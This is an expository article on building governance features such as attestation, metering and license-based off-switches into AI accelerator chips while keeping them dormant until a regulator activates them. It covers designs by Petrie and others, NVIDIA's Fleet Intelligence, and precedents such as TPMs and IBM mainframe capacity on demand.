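# Shipping AI accelerators with dormant governance features for later activation

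## Governance features in AI chips and what it means to ship them switched off

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the computations that train and run AI models. The most common kind is the data center GPU (graphics processing unit), such as NVIDIA's H100. A leading developer may train a single model on more than 100,000 of these chips. A governance feature is a function in the chip that lets someone other than the user verify, measure or restrict how the chip is used. Some of these features are already in chips on sale, and others exist only as designs.

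One proposal is to build governance features into accelerators now but leave them switched off. The chips would work normally for their buyers. A regulator, or the parties to an international agreement, could later activate a feature in chips already in use. The reason to act early is that hardware changes slowly. The Center for a New American Security's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to secure such features. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the same researchers' estimate that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A government that started only when it needed a feature would therefore wait five and a half to eight years. Including the features early would let governments decide later without that delay, but buyers would have to pay for and depend on chips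 with a capability whose later use they do not control.

The literature mostly mentions this idea in passing. CNAS wrote that governance features "need not be used immediately" once rules require them in the most powerful chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose of technical research as making tools that developers and governments "can choose to use (or not use) in the future". Both works discuss governance features in general, so applying their arguments to features shipped switched off requires some inference.

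### Why the chip

A seller can withhold a physical chip from a particular buyer, whereas anyone who has a released program, training data or a published algorithm can copy it and pass it on. There are also few sellers. O'Gara and colleagues point to NVIDIA in chip design, TSMC in fabrication and ASML in manufacturing equipment. They also cite an estimate that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule for these chips would leave nearly all other computing unaffected. Ansari adds that large training runs are detectable because they draw a lot of power, and that a count of arithmetic operations gives regulators a measurable but rough proxy for an AI system's capability.

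Most of that concerns who gets a chip, but other properties matter more after the sale. Each chip can carry its own secret key, its owner cannot copy it, and its firmware can be restricted to versions from the maker. A rule built into the chip therefore stays with it when it is resold or taken across a border. Rules in ordinary programs are easier to escape, because one person can remove them and share the modified version. However, the owner of a chip has time to attack it and perhaps a laboratory, and CNAS warned that commercial security features do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

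### Attestation, metering and licensing

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware or configuration that others can check. Intel (2026) documents a working version for NVIDIA's H100 and newer B200 GPUs. A company renting a GPU could use it to check that the GPU is genuine and unaltered. Software on the server requests a signed report from the GPU. The report includes a fresh random number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. An NVIDIA verification service then compares the measurements in the report with "golden measurements", the reference values NVIDIA stores for its own firmware and drivers, and returns the result as a signed token. Intel's sample token gives the hardware model and shows that secure boot was on and debugging off. It also includes a single true-or-false verdict for all the GPUs in the request, but no information about what they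 have been computing.

Metering keeps a tamper-resistant record of how much computation a chip has done, or of what kind. A simple meter would count clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A chip running continuously at one billion cycles per second adds about 86 trillion to the count each day, so an inspector who read the meter twice, a month apart, could tell whether the chip had sat unused or run the whole time. O'Gara and colleagues report the researcher James Petrie's argument for counting cycles, which is that they are fairly easy to track, carry a lower risk of tampering, and are a good proxy for the number of operations in a training run. Other quantities reveal more about the kind of work. Heavy traffic between chips suggests that a model spread across many of them is being trained or used, and frequent use of the floating-point units suggests high-accuracy matrix multiplication.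 Tracking several quantities at once would make cheating harder and give regulators other measures to use if training methods changed.

Under licensing, a chip works, or works fully, only while it holds a valid signed permission. This license is a small file that the chip reads, and is different from the export license that a government grants to a seller. In one scheme from the research organization RAND, which Ansari summarizes, a GPU falls to 1% of its computational performance when its license runs out. The license interval, the time or amount of use that one license covers, might be a fixed number of operations, after which the owner must obtain a new license.

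The license provider signs each license file, and the chip checks the signature against a key in memory that nobody can alter, which stops owners from writing their own licenses. A serial number that rises with each new license stops an owner from reusing an old one, and a device number ties the license to one chip. The chip also needs a trustworthy meter or clock to detect when the license interval has ended.

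Attestation, metering and licensing all depend on the same few parts. The root of trust is the part of a chip that holds its keys and checks other code before it runs. A fuse is a bit that can be written only once, which the manufacturer can use to fix a setting or a key permanently. Signed firmware is low-level chip software that the chip accepts only with a valid signature from an approved key. On the H100, according to the RAND work that Ansari describes, NVIDIA fuses keys into the GPU at manufacture, and the chip verifies the signature on its firmware at start-up before running it. An owner who wipes the server and replaces its operating system still cannot load homemade firmware onto the GPU. Whoever holds the signing key can change the behavior of a chip that someone else owns, which is useful for fixing bugs and is also the obvious way to activate a feature after sale.

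### What counts as dormant

A dormant feature is a governance feature that is physically present in a chip when it is sold but has no effect until an authorized change, called activation, turns it on. The activation authority is the person, agency or group whose cryptographic approval the chip accepts for that change.

"No effect" is a strict condition. Before activation, the chip must run at full speed, send no data and block no workloads. A meter that records the owner's activity from the first day fails this condition because it is already active, even if nobody can read it until a regulator unlocks it. Activation would expose the owner's past activity as well as future activity.

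"Physically present" is harder to apply to features that depend on firmware. CNAS suggested that firmware updates could add an early version of an operating license to exported chips. A chip awaiting that update would have the keys and signature checks but no license logic. The feature would be absent at the time of sale, although the hardware it needs would be there. A buyer who inspected the chip would find only the ordinary security parts that most modern processors contain.

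The table sets a dormant feature beside the arrangements that people most easily confuse with it.

| | In the chip at sale? | Effect before anyone acts | Who can turn it on | Does the buyer know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent feature | No | None | Nobody, without new hardware or firmware | Nothing to know |
| Dormant feature | Yes | None | The activation authority | Yes |
| Active feature | Yes | Works from first use | Already on | Usually |
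| Opt-in service | Yes, or in software that the owner installs | None | The owner | Yes |
| Secret backdoor | Yes | None that the owner can see | Whoever planted it | No |

A dormant feature could use the same circuits as a secret backdoor, but its seller tells the buyer that it is there, what it can do and who may activate it. None of this is visible from the outside of a chip, which helps explain why accusations of hidden backdoors are so hard to resolve.

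Attestation that works but that nobody is required to use is harder to classify. If the owner of an H100 in a data center has never run an attestation check, the feature is still an opt-in service under the definition, because the owner can start it without an activation authority. It looks dormant only because the circuits and keys are in place but idle. Intel's C-language software, for example, needs the GPU's confidential-computing mode switched on, which whoever runs the server can do. Verification depends on NVIDIA's reference values, but NVIDIA does not have to unlock anything in the chip.

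If a government orders every owner to attest once a month, the chip does not change. The owner has a new duty, and a court, regulator or supplier can penalize anyone who ignores it. Activating a dormant license check does change the chip, which will then slow down when its license lapses, whatever the owner decides. A government can therefore get part of the intended benefit of dormancy from attestation that already works but that nobody yet has to use. It can impose the duty later, on chips already in use, and there is no activation mechanism for an attacker to steal. However, the chip does not enforce the duty, which matters most when owners are beyond the reach of the government's courts.

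### What current chips contain

In a 2024 report, CNAS argued that much of the necessary functionality was already in wide use. It said that AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA sold chips with many of the needed components, and cited iPhones that block unauthorized applications and Google's remote checks that chips in its data centers remain uncompromised. It also said that AI chips had some but not all of the components of its proposed design, and that existing technology needed hardening before it could be relied on against a determined adversary.

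Two years on, the features differ in readiness. Attestation of a GPU's identity and firmware is commercially available. Metering is partly built. Ansari, who graded 20 governance mechanisms for technical readiness, notes that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. But engineers designed these counters for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware interfaces and not tamper-resistant. Ansari rates proper on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as still requiring research and development. He gives the same rating to proving what a GPU has computed to a standard that a regulator could rely on. This is a much larger task than proving the GPU is genuine, particularly when a training run spans thousands of chips.

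The most prominent use of attestation in current accelerators is Fleet Intelligence, a free NVIDIA monitoring service. The owner installs an open-source program on each server, which sends data such as temperature, power, errors and utilization to NVIDIA's cloud, and the owner views the whole fleet on a dashboard. NVIDIA describes the program as read-only. To check a GPU's integrity, the program collects signed measurements from it and forwards them to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence covers the Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of data center GPUs, but doesn't offer attestation on Hopper. Intel documents another way to attest the H100, so the restriction seems to come from Fleet Intelligence rather than the chip.

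When NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, it called the service opt-in and presented it as a way to keep GPUs healthy and busy. On November 6, 2026, however, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud providers in the region had to register with the service to become official NVIDIA partners. On November 30, NVIDIA said it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU computing) outside the United States, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export control agency. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Three days later, NVIDIA's chief executive told a Senate committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) that the company had developed and deployed the technology to help detect and prevent chip smuggling.

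Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that NVIDIA had given no start date for the requirement, no list of covered models and no consequence for an operator that declines. NVIDIA also gave no total for its installed base, so the share under monitoring is unknown. The location check relies on server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News relayed an estimate from Georgetown University researchers that such timing methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best and cannot show who is using a chip. Congress may still impose a broader duty through the Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills that Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)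 listed as candidates for the Senate's annual defense bill.

Fleet Intelligence closely resembles the monthly attestation order, but it is a real case. NVIDIA made an optional check a condition for one class of customer and announced no change to the chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia who would adopt the tool if it helped customers win approval for GPUs, though he also called the new US rules "another hurdle".

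NVIDIA rejects stronger features outright. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which the company published in August 2025, stated that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. NVIDIA's later announcement of the monitoring service added that they have no hardware tracking technology. The company supports optional software that the user controls, but it called a hardwired control a permanent flaw. The monitoring software will soon be mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States, so the distinction now depends on what the software can do to a GPU. NVIDIA said in 2025 that the software could not modify one.

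If the company is telling the truth, its current GPUs have no remote license check, active or dormant. Its statement does not rule out the attestation that it advertises. Buyers cannot easily confirm this, because a chip with a well-made dormant feature would behave the same as a chip without one in every test an ordinary customer could run.

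## How a feature is built into a chip and kept inactive

A designer could keep a governance feature inactive in at least four ways: put its circuits behind a fuse, lock its firmware, leave its firmware unwritten, or run its controller with no rules to enforce. The choice determines what activation changes in the chip, whether anyone can undo the change, and how much testing is possible before activation. The published designs for governance features were not made with dormancy in mind, so how they would work in a dormant chip is mostly inference.

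### Four ways to hold a feature inactive

A feature can be built fully into the silicon and kept inactive by a single fuse. The manufacturer leaves the fuse unwritten, and while it reads zero, the rest of the chip ignores the feature's output. Writing the fuse activates the feature. Modern chips can use antifuses, which start out disconnected until a high voltage permanently connects them (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Being able to reverse the activation requires more fuses. If the chip treats an odd number of written fuses as on and an even number as off, ten fuses permit ten changes. Before sale, the manufacturer can test the feature by driving it with a temporary signal in place of the fuse, or by writing the fuse on a few sample chips. After sale, writing the fuse would activate the feature on the customer's chip, so testing in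 the field requires a separate test mode.

A chip can also carry finished firmware that does not run. The code for a license check, for example, could sit in memory beside the ordinary firmware, and the start-up code would skip it unless it found a signed permission. Activating the check then requires only delivering that permission, which is a very small file. O'Gara and colleagues cite a similar commercial system, Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses to unlock functions in certain chips, although those are functions the customer wants. A later signed message can reverse activation if the chip records it in rewritable memory, but not if the chip records it in a fuse. Testing is easier than with a fuse alone, because the manufacturer can issue a permission that covers one chip for one day, and outside researchers can examine the code that would run. However, if someone finds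 a flaw in the code three years after the sale, the manufacturer has to send out a firmware update, and a chip that accepts such updates has less need to carry the locked code.

A chip can also ship with the hardware a governance feature needs before anyone has written the firmware to use it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes this approach for chips already on the market. The manufacturer would write new firmware containing a license check and the regulator's public key, sign it, and send it to owners. The update would also raise a version ratchet, a number in protected memory that can only increase. The chip rejects any firmware with a lower version number, so owners could not go back to the old firmware, which had no license check. Petrie infers that the H100 already has the essential parts, because NVIDIA's product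 brief lists both signature checking and this rollback protection. He estimates that a proof of concept would take three months of work and a more robust version six.

The ratchet only blocks a return to older firmware, so the manufacturer could still reverse the activation by releasing a newer version without the license check. The weak point is testing, because nobody can test or inspect code that does not exist yet. The delivery route is used regularly, though, since every ordinary firmware update goes through it.

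Petrie's design also shows a problem that can arise when a manufacturer hasn't planned for the feature. To stop an owner from using a license twice, the chip needs a tamper-resistant record of the licenses it has already used. Petrie suggests keeping this record in spare fuses, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them. His example license covers 10^15 clock cycles, or about 11.6 days of continuous use at one billion cycles per second. At one fuse per license, 100 spare fuses would last a little over three years and 50 would last about 19 months. The regulator could make the fuses last longer by issuing larger licenses, but refusing to issue a new one would then take longer to have an effect. Alternatively, the chip could request fresh authorization each time it started, with a random number in the request, and would then need no record of old licenses. A manufacturer that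 expected the feature could also have reserved more fuses.

The remaining option is a controller that runs from the first day with an empty rule set. Loading a signed set of rules activates the feature without changing the circuits, and loading an empty set deactivates it again. This option allows the most extensive testing, because the controller can apply a draft rule to real work and record what it would have blocked. Those records would show the owner's activity, however, so the tests would have to run on the manufacturer's own chips or with the owner's consent. Because the controller runs even while the feature is dormant, a bug in it could also slow or stop the chip before activation.

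Across the four approaches, running more of a feature before activation lets its designers test it better but makes it harder to assure a buyer that it has no effect. A fuse gives the clearest dormant state, but it commits everyone to circuits the designer chose years earlier.

### What must exist at manufacture

An update can change how a chip uses its circuits but cannot add new ones. The table shows how this limit affects attestation, metering and licensing.

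| | Must exist at manufacture | Can wait until activation or later |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Device key that the owner cannot read; outside record of the matching public key; means of measuring firmware | Contents and format of the report; how often owners must report; who receives the report |
| Metering | Counters connected to each quantity of interest; memory that survives a power cut; protection against resets | Which counts to report; thresholds; formulas that combine several counts |
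| Licensing | Protected meter or clock; defense against reused licenses; a gate that can stop or slow the chip | License interval; speed of an unlicensed chip; rules on who qualifies |

The device key has to come first because everything else relies on being able to identify the chip. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate its own key pair, which is safer than copying one in from outside, and that a registry hold the public half. A new key generated at activation would have to be signed by an older key from the factory, or an outsider would have no reason to believe that it belonged to that chip.

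Attestation is the easiest of the three functions to extend later. Petrie, for instance, wanted owners to prove that they had raised the version ratchet, and he hoped that the manufacturer could add the ratchet value as a field in the H100's report if it was not already there. A dormant attestation feature would include the key and the signing circuit, but its firmware would not issue reports until activation. The basic identity check is already opt-in, so there is little reason to keep it dormant. Dormancy makes more sense for reports that would reveal something about the owner's work.

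A dormant meter needs an additional control that holds its count at zero until activation. After activation, the count must survive a loss of power. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, while a count of arithmetic operations changes billions of times a second. One solution from O'Gara and colleagues is to keep the running count in fast memory, copy it to flash every hour or so, and add a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the final value if the power fails. The capacitor must be included when the hardware is made, because a later update cannot add it. Unlike the existing performance counters, which the user can reset, a governance meter should reset only on permitted occasions, such as a license renewal.

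The choice of what to count is also permanent. If a manufacturer connected the protected meter only to the floating-point units, and developers later moved most of their training to integer arithmetic, the meter would not count the integer operations, however low a regulator set the threshold. It therefore makes sense to connect the meter to more quantities than anyone currently plans to use. A regulator can set thresholds later, but it will have trouble setting them well if it has never seen readings from ordinary customers.

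Licensing requires the most demanding hardware because it must be able to interfere with the chip's operation. The license itself is only a file, so its terms can be set after the chip ships, but the gate, which is the hardware that blocks a function without a valid license, must be built in beforehand. O'Gara and colleagues note that an expired license might disable all of a chip's functions or only one, such as memory transfers. The gate's location determines which of these restrictions a regulator can choose later. If the only gate is on the links between chips, a later rule could break up a large cluster but could not stop a chip from working alone.

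A chip with a dormant feature must hold the activation authority's public key to check the activation order, but that authority might not exist when the chip is made. For example, a chip made in 2027 could not contain the key of a treaty body founded in 2030. The manufacturer could hold the first key and use it to appoint a successor, or the chip could keep a list of keys that a signed update can change. Either solution makes the method of changing keys as sensitive as the feature itself.

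### Petrie's embedded off-switch

The most detailed design for licensing built into the silicon comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. His earlier firmware proposal relied on a few security parts that an attacker could concentrate on. The new one spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the accelerator. Each block controls a simple but necessary piece of logic, such as a switch that sends data left or right depending on its address. The blocks work independently, and each follows the same sequence:

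1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use. It is 128 bits long, and the randomness comes from a circuit that can be as small as about 70 transistors.
3. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them to the authorizer, probably by way of the chip's owner.
4. The authorizer uses its private key to sign a license for each nonce and returns the licenses to the chip.
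5. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own wiring. If the license is valid, the block raises its allowance by a set amount.
6. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block permits. When it reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

The nonce stops an owner from reusing a license, because the block will then require a license for a different nonce. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licenses, the probability of a new nonce matching an old one would be about 10^-25. An attacker would not learn a useful secret by taking the chip apart, since the blocks contain only the public key. The exchange requires the chip to send data out, which may worry the operator of a data center with no outside connection. Petrie estimates the amount at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each would total 160 kilobytes.

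Most of a block's size comes from the circuit that checks signatures. A compact version takes about 9,000 logic gates, and at the usual conversion of four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the block. For a chip with 10,000 blocks, the calculation is:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an H100 = 0.005, or 0.5%

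The estimate treats area as proportional to the number of transistors. It leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licenses around the chip, and Petrie acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the physical layout. Even if the estimate is several times too low, the blocks would occupy only a few percent of the chip.

The large number of blocks is the main defense. An attacker usually needs to find only one weakness, but here they would have to bypass thousands of separate circuits without damaging the logic beside them, because a fault in any part of the chip would spoil its calculations.

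### The permissive state and the latch

As published, this design cannot be dormant because its allowance starts at zero. A chip cannot perform any operations until it receives a license, so the buyer would need the authorizer's cooperation from the first day.

Neither a very large license nor automatic approval solves this problem. If the seller gave each buyer one enormous license, the allowance would still return to zero whenever the chip lost power, and after the restart the blocks would generate new nonces that the old license does not match. If the authorizer instead approved every request automatically until a government decided otherwise, the licensing system would still be active. Each chip would depend on an outside service every time it started, and an outage at the authorizer could idle a data center that had broken no rule. Petrie's earlier firmware proposal avoids this problem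 because a chip has no license check until it receives the update.

A dormant version of the off-switch must add a permissive state, in which a block lets data through regardless of its allowance, and a latch, or one-way switch, that ends this state. After activation, the block would behave exactly as Petrie describes. An antifuse is a natural choice for the latch because the owner cannot reset it. It would take up little room, since one of Petrie's alternative block designs already includes about 2,000 antifuse bits to count daily licenses over five years.

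The latch then becomes the critical part, since an attacker who keeps it from closing never has to defeat the license check. The designer has to decide how many latches to use. If the whole chip had one latch, all 10,000 blocks would depend on the same signal. Holding that signal in the permissive position would disable the license check in every block at once, which would defeat the purpose of having thousands of independent checks.

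Giving each block its own latch would restore the protection but multiply the risk of accidental activation. Suppose, for illustration, that each latch has a one-in-a-million chance of closing by mistake during the chip's life. With 10,000 latches, about 1% of chips would have at least one block requiring a license that nobody was issuing, and one halted block can be enough to spoil the chip's results. The designer could require two antifuses to close in each block before it left the permissive state. If the errors were independent, the risk would fall to about one chip in 100 million.

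Activation would also depend on the power supply. Writing an antifuse takes a high voltage, which in Petrie's alternative design comes from a source outside the block that several blocks probably share. He warns that an attacker might be able to disable that source. The blocks in a dormant chip could then receive a valid activation order and confirm its signature but be unable to make the change permanent. A chip in a permissive state keeps running if it misses its order, whereas failures in Petrie's original design tend to favor the regulator because a chip that loses power or contact stops.

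A truly dormant chip can be activated only if the order also gets past its owner. Petrie chose a design that stops without regular approval because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected or in an unknown place. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, likewise argue that withholding a license is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the device. The latch depends on the kind of signal that the original design avoided. A designer could make the permissive state expire after, for instance, three years of use, but the owner would then need an extension even if no government ever activated the feature, which amounts to a three-year license interval.

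Once the latch has closed, the chip depends on licenses for the rest of its life unless the design includes a way to reverse activation. Petrie notes that destroying the authorizer's keys would disable chips permanently, and he proposes keeping several backups. A dormant design could add a second antifuse that permanently returns the block to the permissive state, so that owners could keep using their chips if the authority closed down, but this would also give attackers a second component to target.

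Long dormancy would also hide defects. In the original design, a faulty signature check becomes apparent as soon as the block rejects a valid license. In the permissive state, the same fault has no visible effect, and the owner might discover it only years later, when the latch closed and the chip stopped working. The blocks would therefore need a test mode in which they generate a nonce, check a license and report the result while the gate stays open. The manufacturer could run this test before sale, and owners could repeat it later. It would not test the latch, which can close only once.

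### FlexHEG

The alternative is to put a small computer beside the accelerator and choose the rules later. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) consists of a guarantee processor and a tamper-proof enclosure around both the processor and the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues place the processor between the chip and the outside world, where it can monitor the data and instructions going in and out. It can encrypt data so that only an approved device can read it, and it can sign statements about what the chip has done. Petrie and Aarne call the part on the data path an interlock. If all data has to pass through the interlock, the guarantee processor can stop a workload even if the accelerator's internal design is unknown or untrusted.

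The same device can be used only to verify claims or also to enforce rules. With verification only, the owner can prove to others that, for example, training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, but nothing prevents the owner from exceeding that amount. With enforced rules, the guarantee processor blocks training runs that exceed the limit. The manufacturer would typically install a rule set at the factory, and authorized parties could change it later. An empty rule set would make enforcement dormant while leaving verification available as an opt-in service. In an intermediate arrangement, owners voluntarily bind their chips to a rule for a fixed period and cannot release them early.

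Petrie and Aarne work through one rule that shows how much can be left to software. The rule counts all the floating-point operations that contributed to a result, even when the work moves among thousands of accelerators. Each interlock keeps a separate count for every accelerator that has contributed, because a single running total would count some operations twice. If one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 instead of the true 3,000. To prevent this, each interlock sends its log of counts ahead of any data, and the receiving interlock keeps the higher of the two counts for each accelerator. For a million accelerators, the log would take up about 30 megabytes. With this system in place, a limit on training is a single number in the rule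 set, and activation could consist of changing that number from "no limit" to 10^26.

FlexHEG therefore needs no latch like the one in the off-switch. Other parts of it are hard to keep dormant, especially the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification, because an inspector can see that someone has opened it. Enforcement against a determined owner requires an enclosure that detects the intrusion and permanently disables the accelerator before the owner can get around the rules. If a manufacturer shipped only tamper-evident enclosures, a future regulator could load enforcement rules but couldn't rely on them.

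The stronger enclosure's sensors must operate from the day the manufacturer seals it, on battery power if necessary, because an owner could otherwise alter the device before activation. A false alarm in that period would destroy a working accelerator to protect an inactive feature. The manufacturer could instead limit the response to erasing the device key, so that the chip would continue to compute. But the owner could then remove the interlock and ignore any later rules, and the missing key would show an inspector only that something had happened.

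Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the guarantee processor might block any chip that has gone too long, perhaps three months, without a firmware update. A dormant version would have to omit this requirement, because it could stop a chip whose owner had only neglected an update. Without the requirement, an owner who heard that enforcement rules were coming could decline to install them. An empty rule set is easier to build and test than a latch, but activating it still requires an order that the owner can block.

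The interlock may also affect performance. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic takes about 75 operations per byte. This would equal roughly 3% of the chip's computing power for the 900 gigabytes per second that can pass over the fast links between GPUs, and about 11% for all traffic to and from its main memory. They expect dedicated circuits to handle the encryption, and a dormant interlock could pass data through unencrypted. The data would still have to go through the interlock, however, and Ansari regards the slowdown from routing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor as an open engineering question. A seller who promised that the dormant feature had no effect on performance would need to measure this on the finished product.

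Some of the hardware may already be in place. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors on each GPU for tasks such as management and security, and new firmware might turn some of them into a limited guarantee processor. The network card could also be used, because it carries the traffic that leaves the server and an outside company could replace it. In either case, the FlexHEG feature could not run until someone wrote its firmware. It would then be a running controller with an empty rule set.

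Ansari compares where the two designs are vulnerable. The off-switch is highly redundant, but its blocks are spread across the chip with no single protective boundary. FlexHEG is easier to enclose, but its one guarantee processor is a single point of failure. Dormancy narrows this difference, because a single latch would give the off-switch a similar weak point. The designs still differ greatly in what activation could do. The off-switch can only permit or stop computation, although Petrie suggests that later versions could approve particular workloads. An activation authority could load a much wider range of rules into FlexHEG, including some that nobody had thought of when the chip was sold.

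Both designs are a long way from production. They rely on on-chip metering, and Ansari cites an assessment that such mechanisms have no functional prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype, but it observes an accelerator's power consumption from outside and does not control its data. A government that wanted a dormant option in the next generation of accelerators would realistically choose hardware that stays inactive until firmware is supplied, with extra fuses, protected counters and a suitable gate reserved at manufacture.

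## What happened to earlier products that shipped with features switched off

Hardware reserved for a dormant feature might sit unused for years before anyone needs it. Several computer makers have some experience of this because they have sold products with working functions switched off. Two other products, the Pentium III and the Clipper chip, are relevant because they gave outsiders a capability that the buyer had not asked for.

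### Trusted Platform Modules and Windows 11

The closest parallel is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a root of trust for a PC. It stores keys, records which software the PC loads at start-up, and can sign that record for someone else to check. Some TPMs are separate chips, and others are built into the main processor.

Microsoft told manufacturers in 2016 that all new PCs would have to support Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0 and have it enabled, according to gHacks' *How to enable TPM 2.0 on your PC*. Existing PCs were exempt. In 2021, Microsoft made TPM 2.0 a condition of running Windows 11. Most PCs sold in between had a suitable module, so the hardware had spread through ordinary PC replacement before Windows 11 required it, which is the purpose of including a feature early.

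Many of the modules were off, however. Microsoft's *Enable TPM 2.0 on your PC* says that most motherboards sold to people who build their own PCs ship with the TPM disabled. Intel's *What Is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)?* says that the maker of a finished PC may have turned it off too. To turn it on, the owner had to restart the PC into its firmware settings and find a switch that had no standard name. Microsoft lists seven possible labels, including "Security Device", "AMD fTPM switch" and "Intel PTT", and refers anyone who gets stuck to the PC's manufacturer. Because the change needed no signature or outside permission, a disabled TPM is strictly an opt-in service, not a dormant feature.

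The best figures on compliance with Windows 11's TPM requirement come from Lansweeper, whose software inventories business computers. Its first audit covered about 30 million Windows devices at 60,000 organizations. TechRadar's *Windows 11 TPM requirements will cause massive headaches for businesses* reported that only about half of the workstations had a TPM that met the requirement. More than 19% failed, and another 28% either had no compatible TPM or had it switched off. In 2023, Lansweeper found that 74.80% of 33 million devices passed, just under 9% failed, and 16.44% had no compatible TPM or had it switched off.

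The 16.44% combines owners who only needed to change a setting with owners who needed a new PC. The share of workstations that could not meet the TPM rule was therefore between about 9%, if every owner in that group only needed to change the setting, and about 25%, if they all needed a new PC. The trend is also uneven. TechRadar reported that the same category stood at 35% in the 2022 audit, though different samples may explain part of the change. The figures for home PCs could also differ.

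Windows can also miss a feature that is switched off. Its TPM tool may display "Compatible TPM cannot be found" on a PC whose module is present but disabled. A regulator that scanned running machines to count the accelerators able to accept an activation order would face the same problem on a larger scale. The manufacturer's production records, matched to serial numbers, would be a better guide.

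Unsupported processors were a bigger obstacle than the TPM. In the 2023 audit, 32.43% of workstations had a processor that Windows 11 did not support, so some owners with a working TPM still had to replace the machine. A governance rule that relied on a dormant meter, a recent driver and a particular network card would likewise work only on chips that had all three.

Owners could refuse by staying on Windows 10. Their PCs kept working, but Microsoft stopped providing free security fixes on October 14, 2025. The pressure worked slowly. Using data from more than 8 million devices, Dochy (2025) found in *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* that Windows 11 had overtaken Windows 10 in businesses by a substantial margin that September, four years after its release.

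Microsoft withheld Windows 11 from PCs with the TPM switched off, and owners switched it on themselves. An accelerator manufacturer could try the same approach by offering new drivers only for chips with the governance feature activated. But Windows 11 also uses the TPM to protect the owner, through sign-in and disk encryption. Activating a dormant license check would give the owner no comparable benefit, so the manufacturer would have to rely solely on withholding drivers.

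### Paid unlocking on IBM and Intel processors

IBM has long sold mainframes with more processors installed than the customer has paid to use. IBM's *System z Capacity on Demand* (2012), a slide presentation, calls the extra processors "dormant resources". The customer can turn on more of them later, permanently or for a limited time.

IBM's *Capacity on Demand User's Guide* (2025) describes the current procedure. The customer orders an upgrade record, downloads it to the mainframe's control console, then installs and activates it while the machine keeps running. A temporary record can expire on a set date, after a number of days, or when the customer has used up a supply of prepaid tokens. In one of IBM's examples, a company has a backup data center with three mainframes that normally provide a total of 834 MSUs, a unit of mainframe capacity. If the main site fails, the company can activate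 records that raise the total to 6,759 MSUs, so the backup site usually runs at about 12% of the capacity it could reach.

Some of the supporting arrangements resemble what a governance feature would need:

- **Reporting.** Under the offering that moves capacity between sites, the mainframe logs every configuration change. It sends the log to IBM within 24 hours if the customer has enabled automatic reporting, and otherwise the customer must upload it each month.
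- **Approval.** On the newest mainframes, the customer can require one user to request an activation and a different user to approve it.
- **Early delivery.** Since the z196 generation, IBM has been able to load up to four temporary records at the factory, so that the customer has nothing to download in an emergency.
- **Testing.** A customer can activate backup capacity for up to 10 days as a test and then switch it off again.

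Testing is the mainframe practice most worth copying. A company that relies on dormant processors in a disaster can check beforehand whether they start, which an antifuse latch would not allow. IBM's resale rule would not suit governance features, because it requires the seller to delete all capacity records before the mainframe changes hands, and a governance feature would have to stay with the chip.

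In 2010, Intel tried charging consumers to turn on dormant processor features. *Intel release CPU upgrade cards* (Goodhead, 2010) describes a $50 card for the Pentium G6951, a cheap desktop processor that shipped with 1 megabyte of its 4-megabyte cache switched off. The card turned on that megabyte and hyper-threading, which lets each processor core handle two streams of instructions. According to eWeek, the buyer ran a small installer, typed in a security key and restarted the PC. Intel said it wanted to give people a choice of upgrades without the cost of hiring a technician. Eleven months later, it released cards for three more processors, according to 3DTested's *Intel Releases 3 "Upgrade Cards" for Sandy Bridge*.

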